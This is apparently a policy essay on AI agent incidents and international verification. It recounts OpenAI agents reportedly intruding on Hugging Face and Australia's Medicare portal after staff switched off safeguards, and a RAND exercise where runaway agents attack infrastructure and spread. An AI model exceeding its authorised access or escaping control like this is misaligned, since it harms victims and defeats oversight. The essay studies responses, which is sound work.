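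The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's incident report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, and they got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew the attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and an account on another company's service that also appeared in OpenAI's investigation. On its own, the server's name could have meant that OpenAI was another victim. The matching credentials and account made that much less likely, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that the two cases were probably connected.

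An OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The breach might still be secret if OpenAI had not reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, gives enough detail to break down the delay.

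| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet found the breach in its records | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| OpenAI had sent its warning, but the news had not reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 a.m. to an email address for public tip-offs, and the agency's security team noticed it about a day and a half later. The team spent several days confirming that the weakness was real. This showed that someone could have entered the portal, but the claim that an OpenAI agent had done so came from OpenAI. The public found out on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and said that investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI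 agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Outsiders identified the developer without its help in only one of the three cases, RubyGems, and they could do so because the agents had published their work on a public registry. After an attack on a power grid, most of the evidence would be inside the utility's and the developer's systems, so outside researchers would have much less to examine.

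### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

No one is known to have died in these incidents, and the victims had time to investigate. RAND has tested how officials might respond with less time and much greater damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025.

Each run was a two-hour discussion that required no preparation. The players played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In each of two turns, an expert briefed the players on the crisis, and they discussed what it meant and what to recommend. Note-takers recorded which judgments the players' decisions depended on and which capabilities or plans the players wished they had.

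Fifty people played, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The government could not tell who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. Nobody knew what they were trying to achieve or how to communicate with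 them.

In every run, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A runaway AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, across borders | Essential partner |

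The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive, mainly because of the role each gave China. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to share details of its infected networks. China would have to reveal weaknesses to a state that appeared to be preparing for war, and the United States would have to trust the information it received. Leaders also could not safely start with one response and switch later. If they thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China was responsible and mobilised at once, there would be a 40 per cent chance that they were confronting an innocent state, possibly one whose help they needed. But if they began by cooperating and China was responsible, they might give it time to act against Taiwan.

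Waiting for better evidence was difficult too. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

### What a government can do before it knows

The players looked for "no-regret" options, measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. For the second turn, they also wanted trustworthy communications and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

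The incidents of 2026 support the idea that defenders can respond before they have fully established who or what attacked them. RubyGems suspended new registrations four months before anyone identified the attackers. Hugging Face closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials while it still suspected the wrong kind of attacker. The Australian agency had OpenAI's account of what had happened, but it took the portal offline the same day its testers confirmed the weakness, before the Australian Signals Directorate asked OpenAI for more details.

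Some of these "no-regret" measures could do harm. Isolating a data centre might cut off hospitals that rely on it, and switching it off could destroy records that investigators need. The players were unsure which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut them down selectively and what the economic damage would be. A government could resolve much of this uncertainty in advance by agreeing with operators on what to disconnect first and how to keep essential services running by hand.

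These measures limit the damage without making China an enemy or a partner, so they give investigators more time. But the players thought a runaway agent that had spread widely might be nearly impossible to stop.

### How much the exercise proves

The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the story and chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI. In all four runs, the culprit was a set of AI agents. Players who had recommended cooperation with China could feel vindicated by the second turn, but RAND did not run a version in which China was the culprit. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between the groups are hard to interpret.

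The exercise also does not predict what a real president would do. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, none of them faced the consequences of a mistake, and nobody played the Chinese government. Smith and colleagues report which issues the groups discussed, but not how many players favoured each response. They call their findings an initial view and suggest later runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly.

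The conflict between the three responses is a stronger finding than readers might expect from a small sample, because they can check the reasoning. The exercise's timetable is less convincing, because the fictional investigators had an answer within a week, about as fast as the quickest of the three real cases. An attack that killed 26 people would attract far more investigators than a flood of odd software packages, but they still couldn't search records that only the developer holds.

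### What would make attribution faster

A developer's logs can show which task an agent received, what it did and which outside systems it contacted. OpenAI kept such logs, but searching them for incidents afterwards has been slow and expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had informed over 100 organisations of incidents. If developers kept a searchable index of every outside address their agents contacted, a victim could give them an address and a time and learn within hours whether an agent had contacted it then.

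An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May, two months before the intrusion. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but Wiedermann-Moeller argued that the attack might not have happened if the company had noticed the probing at the time.

Governments can also require developers to report what they find. In November Albanese announced that Australia would make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Until then the companies can decide whether to notify anyone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report.

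Such a duty would have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach without telling the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts better, and had since learned to share partial information. But the duty would not have shortened the 54 days before that, or helped with RubyGems, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't found. Good logs and prompt searches therefore matter more than the deadline. A reporting desk staffed around the clock would remove much of the remaining delay.

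RAND's players also wanted a reliable way to establish an agent's origin or owner. The "oai" labels on RubyGems were a crude identifier that anyone could have copied. A developer could instead attach a digital signature to everything its agents send, which outsiders could check but not forge without the developer's secret key. A valid signature would be strong evidence of whose agent it was, but the lack of one would be little evidence of its origin, because a state hiding its role would leave the signature off and a runaway agent might find a route that bypassed it.

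None of this helps much if the developer is in a rival country and answers only to its own government. Investigators would need a contact who could ask the laboratory to search its logs. Players in all four runs thought cooperation with China was vital against a runaway agent, and they wanted a back channel set up before a crisis. In September 2026, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents, which could serve that purpose. Its value would depend on whether officials at each end could get an answer from a laboratory within hours.

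### A state that blames its own machine

A state could order an attack with an AI agent and then claim that the agent had run out of control. The excuse would be easy to make, and real incidents have made it more plausible. If the victim believed it, the attacker might escape retaliation and even be thanked for helping to clean up.

A state's unsupported claim that an attack was an accident should hardly change the victim's estimate of the probability that it was. Suppose a state would call an attack an accident 90 per cent of the time if it had ordered the attack, and always if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, which raises a 20 per cent estimate of an accident to about 22 per cent. To raise the estimate much further, the victim would need evidence that is harder to produce than a claim.

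Matching records, like those that connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI, can show whose agents carried out an attack but not whether a state directed them. The state would have the same credentials in its files whether it had ordered the attack or lost control of its agents. The instructions would differ, but the state holds them and could delete an order or write a harmless one afterwards. Outside investigators would therefore need access to complete logs with reliable dates and to the people who set the task.

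Investigators could also ask for the model and rerun it on the task it had supposedly been doing. If it attacked outside systems in 30 runs out of 100, the claim of an accident would be much easier to believe. If it never did, they should be more suspicious, although a rare failure might not recur. A state could train a model to misbehave in this test, but it would need time to prepare and would have to let foreigners examine its technology.

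When there is no time for tests, the state's conduct during the attack may be more useful. A government that has lost control of an agent has good reason to help stop it at once, especially if the agent is also damaging that government's networks, while a government that ordered the attack would prefer to let it finish. Investigators should therefore give more weight to working shutdown instructions sent within hours than to an apology sent after the damage.

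The people who run an AI agent can still be responsible for an attack it carries out by accident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the social scientist Hannes Cools told the Associated Press that talk of an AI acting on its own drew some criticism away from OpenAI, whose staff had chosen to switch off safeguards (The Korea Times). Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, replied in effect that the agents' autonomy was real, since they appeared to have carried out the attack on their own. Both can be right, because people can create a danger without intending the attack that results.

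Governments could apply the same reasoning to states, and demand that a state stop its agent and pay for the damage whether or not it ordered the attack. A state would then gain less by falsely claiming an accident. But governments would still need to treat an admitted accident more leniently than a deliberate attack. Otherwise, a state that had lost control of an agent would have little reason to say so while others could still help stop it.

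## Verification that the rival agrees to

Intelligence services can photograph a rival's data centre, but they need the rival's permission to go inside and count the chips. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten methods of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres by how much cooperation each method needs from the suspected state. Satellites and other national technical means need little or no cooperation. Inspections need the state's approval, and the remaining methods depend on special rules for the chips.

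### What consent adds to spying

A declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to check. If a state declares 145,000 chips at a site, inspectors can count them. Declarations also make ordinary intelligence more useful. An unexplained 20-megawatt data centre means little by itself, but if the rival had promised to declare every such site, an analyst who spotted an undeclared one would have found a violation.

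An agreement can even protect each side's spying on the other. Scher notes that nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its national technical means and forbade the other to interfere with them.

Without an agreement, a state's refusal to admit inspectors is almost no evidence of a secret project, because nearly every state would refuse whether or not it had one. Once a state has promised access, refusal breaks that promise. In a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that a treaty could define refusal as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume the refusing state was hiding a more serious one.

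The strength of that presumption should depend on how often honest states refuse. Suppose analysts see a 5 per cent chance that a state is cheating. If cheating states refuse an inspection 60 per cent of the time and honest states 10 per cent, a refusal raises the estimate to 24 per cent. If honest states refuse 50 per cent of the time because they fear the inspectors, the estimate rises only to 6 per cent.

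### Why honest states keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had no weapons to hide, but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that Iraq's weapons programmes were over.

Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains why states so rarely limit their weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could profit by attacking. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. If we ignore the discount for delay, the state that could arm will keep its promise if:

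[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × R ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance that the state would lose, G is what it would gain from success, and k is the cost of the programme.

If λ is 10 per cent, G is 100 and k is 1, the right-hand side is 9. The reward then has to be at least 32 if spies would detect the programme 20 per cent of the time, but 10 is enough if inspectors raise the detection rate to 90 per cent. If the two states would together save 20 by avoiding an arms race, spying alone can't support a deal, because the reward would exceed the savings. Inspections make a deal possible and leave the monitoring state with a gain of 10. But if what its inspectors learn raises the value of an attack to that state by 15, it will do better by breaking the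 deal.

The 1920s and 1930s provide some evidence for this. Britain resisted the inspections that a broad limit on arms would have required, because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period limited only the building of large warships, which spies could monitor without entering a shipyard.

AI inspections could be even riskier. An inspector with access to a model's weights might copy them, and one who learned how a site was powered and cooled could tell saboteurs where to strike. A government that had exaggerated how advanced its AI was would also have Britain's reason for keeping inspectors out.

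*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to find which make the problem worst. It looks at how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and at how widely armed forces and the economy use each one.

| Military and civilian uses | Breadth of use | Examples | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Narrow | Long-range ballistic missiles | Limits, with several workable ways to check them |
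| Hard to distinguish | Narrow | Nuclear technology | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish | Wide | Warships, aircraft | Limits checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Wide | Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons | Almost nothing |

Nuclear plants were hard to classify as civilian or military, because the same equipment can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. States still admitted inspectors, who would learn little there about tanks, aircraft or anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

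Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be one of the technologies that states almost never agree to control. An inspector would have to examine a system's inner workings to learn whether it was military, and armies and companies will use similar systems for nearly everything. This is a strong argument against an agreement to ban military AI. It is a weaker argument against limiting the size of training runs, because inspectors wouldn't have to tell civilian runs from military ones if the limit covered both. Inspections could still expose other secrets, especially if an intelligence agency used the same servers.

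### Checking one data centre

Suppose two states have banned training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the earlier example, which needs 14.5 million chip-days. One has a data centre with 145,000 H100s, and the other wants to know whether a banned run took place there in the past year. Researchers have proposed a five-step check.

The operator begins by declaring the site, the number and type of its chips, and who owns them.

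Inspectors then visit to count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the declaration. If the operator has moved 1 per cent of the chips elsewhere, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Cameras and jointly guarded exits make it harder to move chips after the inspectors leave.

The operator also keeps a record of what the chips do. For a training run, it saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals, with the data, settings and random numbers needed to repeat the work between one copy and the next.

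The inspectors test this record by choosing some intervals at random and rerunning them in a separate data centre that both states trust. They start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the recorded work and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. An operator that had used its chips for something else would have to invent part of the record. If a tenth of the intervals were false, 30 reruns would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Ideally the trusted data centre would report only whether the record was correct, so that the inspectors never saw the model.

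Finally, the inspectors add up the work they have confirmed. The site had about 52.9 million chip-days available in the year, and they need to account for at least 73 per cent of these to rule out the forbidden run. If they account for 80 per cent, 10.6 million remain, which is too few for the run.

An operator could undermine that conclusion by lying about repeated calculations, which chips often perform during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a run in which the chips perform 1.5 times as many operations as the training itself requires. An operator that claimed to repeat work in this way, but didn't, could use a third of the chips' time for something else. A third of the confirmed 80 per cent is 14.1 million chip-days. Added to the 10.6 million already missing, that is easily enough for the forbidden run.

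Inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained computing time from every site. Fourteen data centres of this size, each with only 2 per cent of its time unexplained, would together have enough for a training run that reaches the limit. If training methods became three times as efficient and the states lowered the limit to match, inspectors would need to account for 91 per cent of the computing time at a single site.

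In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of each part of such a system and roughly estimated how long each would take to develop. Their table includes two alternatives to reruns.

| Part | Feasibility | Time to develop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year | Millions of chips already sold |
| Count of chips on site | High | Under 1 year | Access for foreign inspectors |
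| Record of training runs | High | Under 1 year | Extremely sensitive contents |
| Rerun of a sample | Medium | 1–5 years | A data centre both sides trust |
| Accounting for chip time | Medium | Under 1 year | Repeated calculations |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | New methods of training over slow connections |
| Secure monitoring device beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years | New hardware that neither side has secretly altered |

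Limiting the connections is the most attractive of these for a government that needs to act quickly. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the huge amounts of data that chips exchange during a large training run. The inspectors would need to examine cables and network equipment, but not code. The limits might also block permitted uses, such as generating video.

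States can also make up for missing technology by granting more access. Inspectors who could read all the code on a site's chips wouldn't need a trusted data centre, though few governments would show a rival that much. In an emergency, the rival could unplug the site and let others confirm the shutdown from its power use or heat. That would stop all the site's work, including any training, but it wouldn't show what the chips had done before the shutdown.

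### Six ways to catch the same violation

Any of these checks might fail, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation alone. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

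If each layer had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, all six together would catch it 95 per cent of the time. But with little preparation, states could set up only the three layers that rely on people, which together would catch it 78 per cent of the time. Even that may be too high, because staff who are too loyal to report a project might also lie in interviews and refuse to spy for a foreign service.

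As of July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get round the equipment until researchers had solved a long list of problems. Engineers still needed to build trusted computing clusters, tamper-proof enclosures and ways to detect data designed to fool a rerun. Baker's team found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but none has yet withstood a capable state's attempt to defeat it. They recommend pilot programmes and attacks on prototypes to find out which ideas work.

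### Complying sites, weak models and secret projects

A government could use these methods to support three different claims about a rival. The easiest to verify is that a declared site complies with a limit, because inspectors know where the site is and how many chips it has, and the operator has to account for them.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder, because the rival might offer inspectors an older or weakened model. If the rival consents, inspectors can compare the weights they test with those running on its servers. Inspectors could run the test inside a protected part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Scher and Thiergart think researchers have nearly solved this in theory for basic tests, but that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state.

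Even if inspectors test the right model, its failure at a task is weak evidence that it can't do the task. If a model fails 300 attempts to break into a network, inspectors can be fairly confident that its success rate with those tools is below 1 per cent. But the rate could still be 0.1 per cent, in which case a rival that made 10,000 attempts should expect about ten successes. Scher concludes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

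Showing that no secret project exists is the hardest task, because there is no site to visit and no model to test. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem in enforcing a ban on frontier AI research. He lists 28 mechanisms that could help, though he marks five as not strictly verification.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, international search warrants, sting operations |
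| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, signed statements from staff |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training for unfamiliar methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
| Spread of technology | 3 | Secrecy about methods and data, tighter control of capable models |

Many of these measures have precedents. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, and the right may not deter much cheating if states are reluctant to use it.

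Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the best ways of finding secret projects. Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each staff member had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a year, a project with 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and a project with 20 people would have an 18 per cent chance.

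### Whether layers of checks can be enough

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give the most optimistic assessment in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think this despite assuming that training methods improve quickly and that states can split training across many small sites with little loss. They are less hopeful about detecting AI emergencies, which they rate "maybe" after five years, and about AI weapons, where they expect only limited verification.

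This isn't fully independent support for the RAND paper, because Miles Brundage is an author of both. Scher is also an author of the Oxford-led report, though it states that its authors don't necessarily agree with all its claims.

The opposing case is that inspectors can't track new methods the way they can count chips. Developers can test many new methods on a handful of chips, and a researcher can memorise one and take it across a border. As methods improve, checks designed for large sites cover less and less of the danger.

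Scher replies that a secret group that discovered a better method would probably want to use it on the largest clusters, which inspectors would be monitoring. The inspectors could review the training there for undeclared methods. This fails if the group also has a large enough secret cluster, but it would at least keep the discovery away from the best equipment.

Governments could also make the research illegal. Scher speculates that this would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If it fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency that now takes about two years would take about 21 years. Limits on chips would then stay useful for much longer. But criminal law mainly deters private researchers and companies, and a government running a secret project wouldn't prosecute its own staff. AI systems could also make up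 for the missing researchers.

Layered checks could plausibly show that large declared data centres were staying within a limit, if states started building the verification equipment years before they needed it. But the checks are unlikely to show that nobody is improving AI methods on a few dozen chips, so a government that fears a small secret breakthrough would still have to rely mainly on intelligence.

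### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not publicly agreed to any of these inspections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to the two countries' first attempt at talks, in Switzerland in 2024, to discuss the dangers of runaway AI. Their Chinese counterparts dismissed these dangers as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

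Interest in an emergency channel revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Officials discussed AI again in September, just before President Xi Jinping visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the meeting "very successful".

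After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue would cover risks and benefits, while a separate channel would handle AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The two governments still had to decide what counts as an incident. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website might be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's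 threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo added that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, so that the governments would know about them and could warn each other.

By November the American description was a little more detailed. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said they were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

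Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* both rely on the same television interview with him, and neither says whether the dialogue held its promised November session.

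VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. An unsupervised attack by a single drone would break the first version of the promise but might not break the second. Neither version would be easy to check from outside, because an attack looks much the same whether a person or a machine approved it.

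These arrangements are closer to what Vaynman and Volpe recommend for AI, which is to manage what states do with a technology instead of limiting who has it. They acknowledge that other states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. An incident channel would also do little to establish whether a report that China has built AGI is true. Washington could ask through the channel, but Beijing would probably deny the report either way.

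Exchanging methods for testing models may eventually be more useful for verification. If both governments tested for hacking ability in the same way, each could understand the other's results but would still need access to confirm which model the other had tested.

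## How a mistaken belief could lead to an attack

If Beijing denied that a Chinese laboratory had built AGI and Washington didn't believe the denial, Washington might consider attacking the laboratory. This would be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, rather than a pre-emptive one, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. Jacob Stokes, who wrote CNAS's report on the superpowers and AGI, thinks the US government should consider strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China has finished it. Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

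### The argument for attacking first

The case for a preventive attack depends on five premises, and it fails if any of them is wrong.

| Premise | Type | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is near a breakthrough | Technical | The source is lying or mistaken, or the system is weaker than it looks |
| The advantage would be large and lasting | Technical and strategic | Progress is slow, others copy the system, or the rival can't turn it into power |
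| Time is short | Technical | The remaining steps take years, or the system already exists in many copies |
| An attack could stop it | Technical and strategic | The attacker misses a site, or the rival rebuilds |
| Waiting would cost more than attacking | Strategic | The rival has no hostile plans, retaliation is severe, or a cheaper response would work |

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 33 per cent sure of all five. Most intelligence collection concerns the first premise. A spy inside the laboratory might establish that the system works, but couldn't say whether the advantage would last.

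Analysts disagree most about the second premise. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. Others fear that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent system. It also cites analysts who expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it gives much advantage. Nobody can test these claims yet, so a government would be acting on a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist.

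The third and fourth premises are also in tension. Once a laboratory has trained a model, it can copy the parameters to other sites within hours, and a single copy may run on a few dozen chips. Bombing the data centre would then destroy the building but not the model. An attack is more likely to succeed before training finishes, but at that stage there is no system to test and the evidence is weakest.

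Even if the first four premises are true, attacking may not be the best response. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Either would be far less likely than an attack to start a war.

### Why the rival can't simply promise

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway.

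First, each government has private information about its own strength and reasons to lie about it, so a rival's claims and denials about its AI are weak evidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that one side may not know the other has already hacked its systems. Both sides could therefore go to war expecting to win.

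The second reason is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a deal once it becomes stronger. Suppose two states share something worth 10 a year for 20 years, or 200 in total. Today the first state would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war and taking everything, and the war would cost each side 20:

value of war now = 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120

A permanent 70–30 split would give the first state 140 and its rival 60, which is more than the 40 the rival could expect from war. Both should accept. But suppose the rival will have AGI next year, which will reduce the first state's chance of winning to 20 per cent. The rival could then demand a new split, and would concede at most 58 of the remaining 190, because it could expect 132 from fighting. Even if the rival handed over all 10 this year, the first state would end up with at most 68, which is less than it could expect from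 attacking now.

The first state would make the same calculation if it were wrong about the AGI. With no breakthrough coming, its rival could keep to the 70–30 split for 20 years, but it could not prove that it would stay weak. Fearon's two problems are worse together, because the first state's false belief about the laboratory would lead it to dismiss an honest promise.

### How much evidence would seem enough

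Suppose a government has accepted the other premises and only has to decide how sure it must be that the report is true. Let p be the probability that it is true, s the chance that an attack succeeds, L the loss that a successful attack would avert and C the cost of attacking. An attack appears worthwhile if:

p × s × L > C, or p > C ÷ (s × L)

The units are arbitrary. With C at 20 and s at 0.5, the threshold depends on how much the government thinks it would lose. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to reach the threshold from a prior of 2 per cent.

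| Loss averted (L) | Threshold for p | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 33 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 2 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 1 (no evidence at all) |

The second-hand report in the earlier example raised the estimate from 2 per cent to 17 per cent, which is far below the first threshold and far above the second. The government knows the same things about the laboratory in both cases, and only its belief about how large an advantage advanced AI would give has changed.

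The report that might have been a bluff raised the estimated probability that the rival had the system to only slightly more than 4 per cent. With L at 1,000, even that would be enough to justify an attack. In about 24 out of 25 attacks based on such a report, the rival would not have the system.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added the rival's choices to this problem in "Known Unknowns" (2014). They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in weapons. If other states could see that decision perfectly, the threat of an attack would deter it, and there would be no war. But if a state might build in secret, its adversary may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that isn't building weapons.

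The threshold helps to explain why. Suppose a rival can build in complete secrecy, but would find it worthwhile only if an attack were unlikely. Its adversary would always attack if it always built, and never attack if it never built, in which case the rival could safely start. In the stable outcome, the rival builds just often enough to leave its adversary undecided about attacking. With L at 100 and s at 0.5, it builds 40 per cent of the time, so 60 per cent of attacks hit a rival that had built nothing. If attacks always succeeded, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent and the rival would build less often, but 80 per cent of attacks would be mistakes.

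Governments do not literally choose their weapons programmes at random, and Debs and Monteiro's model is more detailed than this one. They illustrate their model with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which fits well because the United States was strong enough to be confident of winning and Iraq turned out to have no active programme.

### What the formula omits

The formula represents the cost of an attack as one number, which hides the chance of a catastrophe. A calculation that includes the worst outcome of the rival's AI should also include the worst outcome of the attack. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. If an attack carried a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war that cost 2,000, the average cost would rise from 20 to 120, and the threshold with L at 1,000 would rise from 4 per cent to 24 per cent. The second-hand report would then no longer be enough to justify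 an attack.

It also compares attacking with doing nothing, when the government could wait and investigate. Suppose a month's work would settle whether the report was true, but would reduce the chance of a successful attack from 50 per cent to 40. With p at 17 per cent and L at 1,000, the average results are:

| Cost of attacking | Attack now | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65 | 64 |
| 120 | −35 | 47 |

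Waiting is only slightly worse than attacking immediately in the first case and much better in the second, because it avoids most of the attacks on an innocent rival. A real investigation would rarely settle the question completely, and the advantage of waiting would shrink if the attack had to come within days. A leader who hears that time is short should therefore ask how anyone knows, because the case for an immediate attack depends as much on that claim as on the report itself.

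An attack might only delay the rival. If the delay were two years, L should include only the harm that a two-year delay would prevent. The rival would probably rebuild in secret, with a stronger motive than before. If the rival learns that its adversary is considering an attack, it may hide its chips or attack first. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

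Estimates of p and L are also linked. A leader who is convinced that AI will soon transform everything will probably find a report of a breakthrough more believable and expect larger consequences from it. One mistaken theory of AI can therefore raise both estimates.

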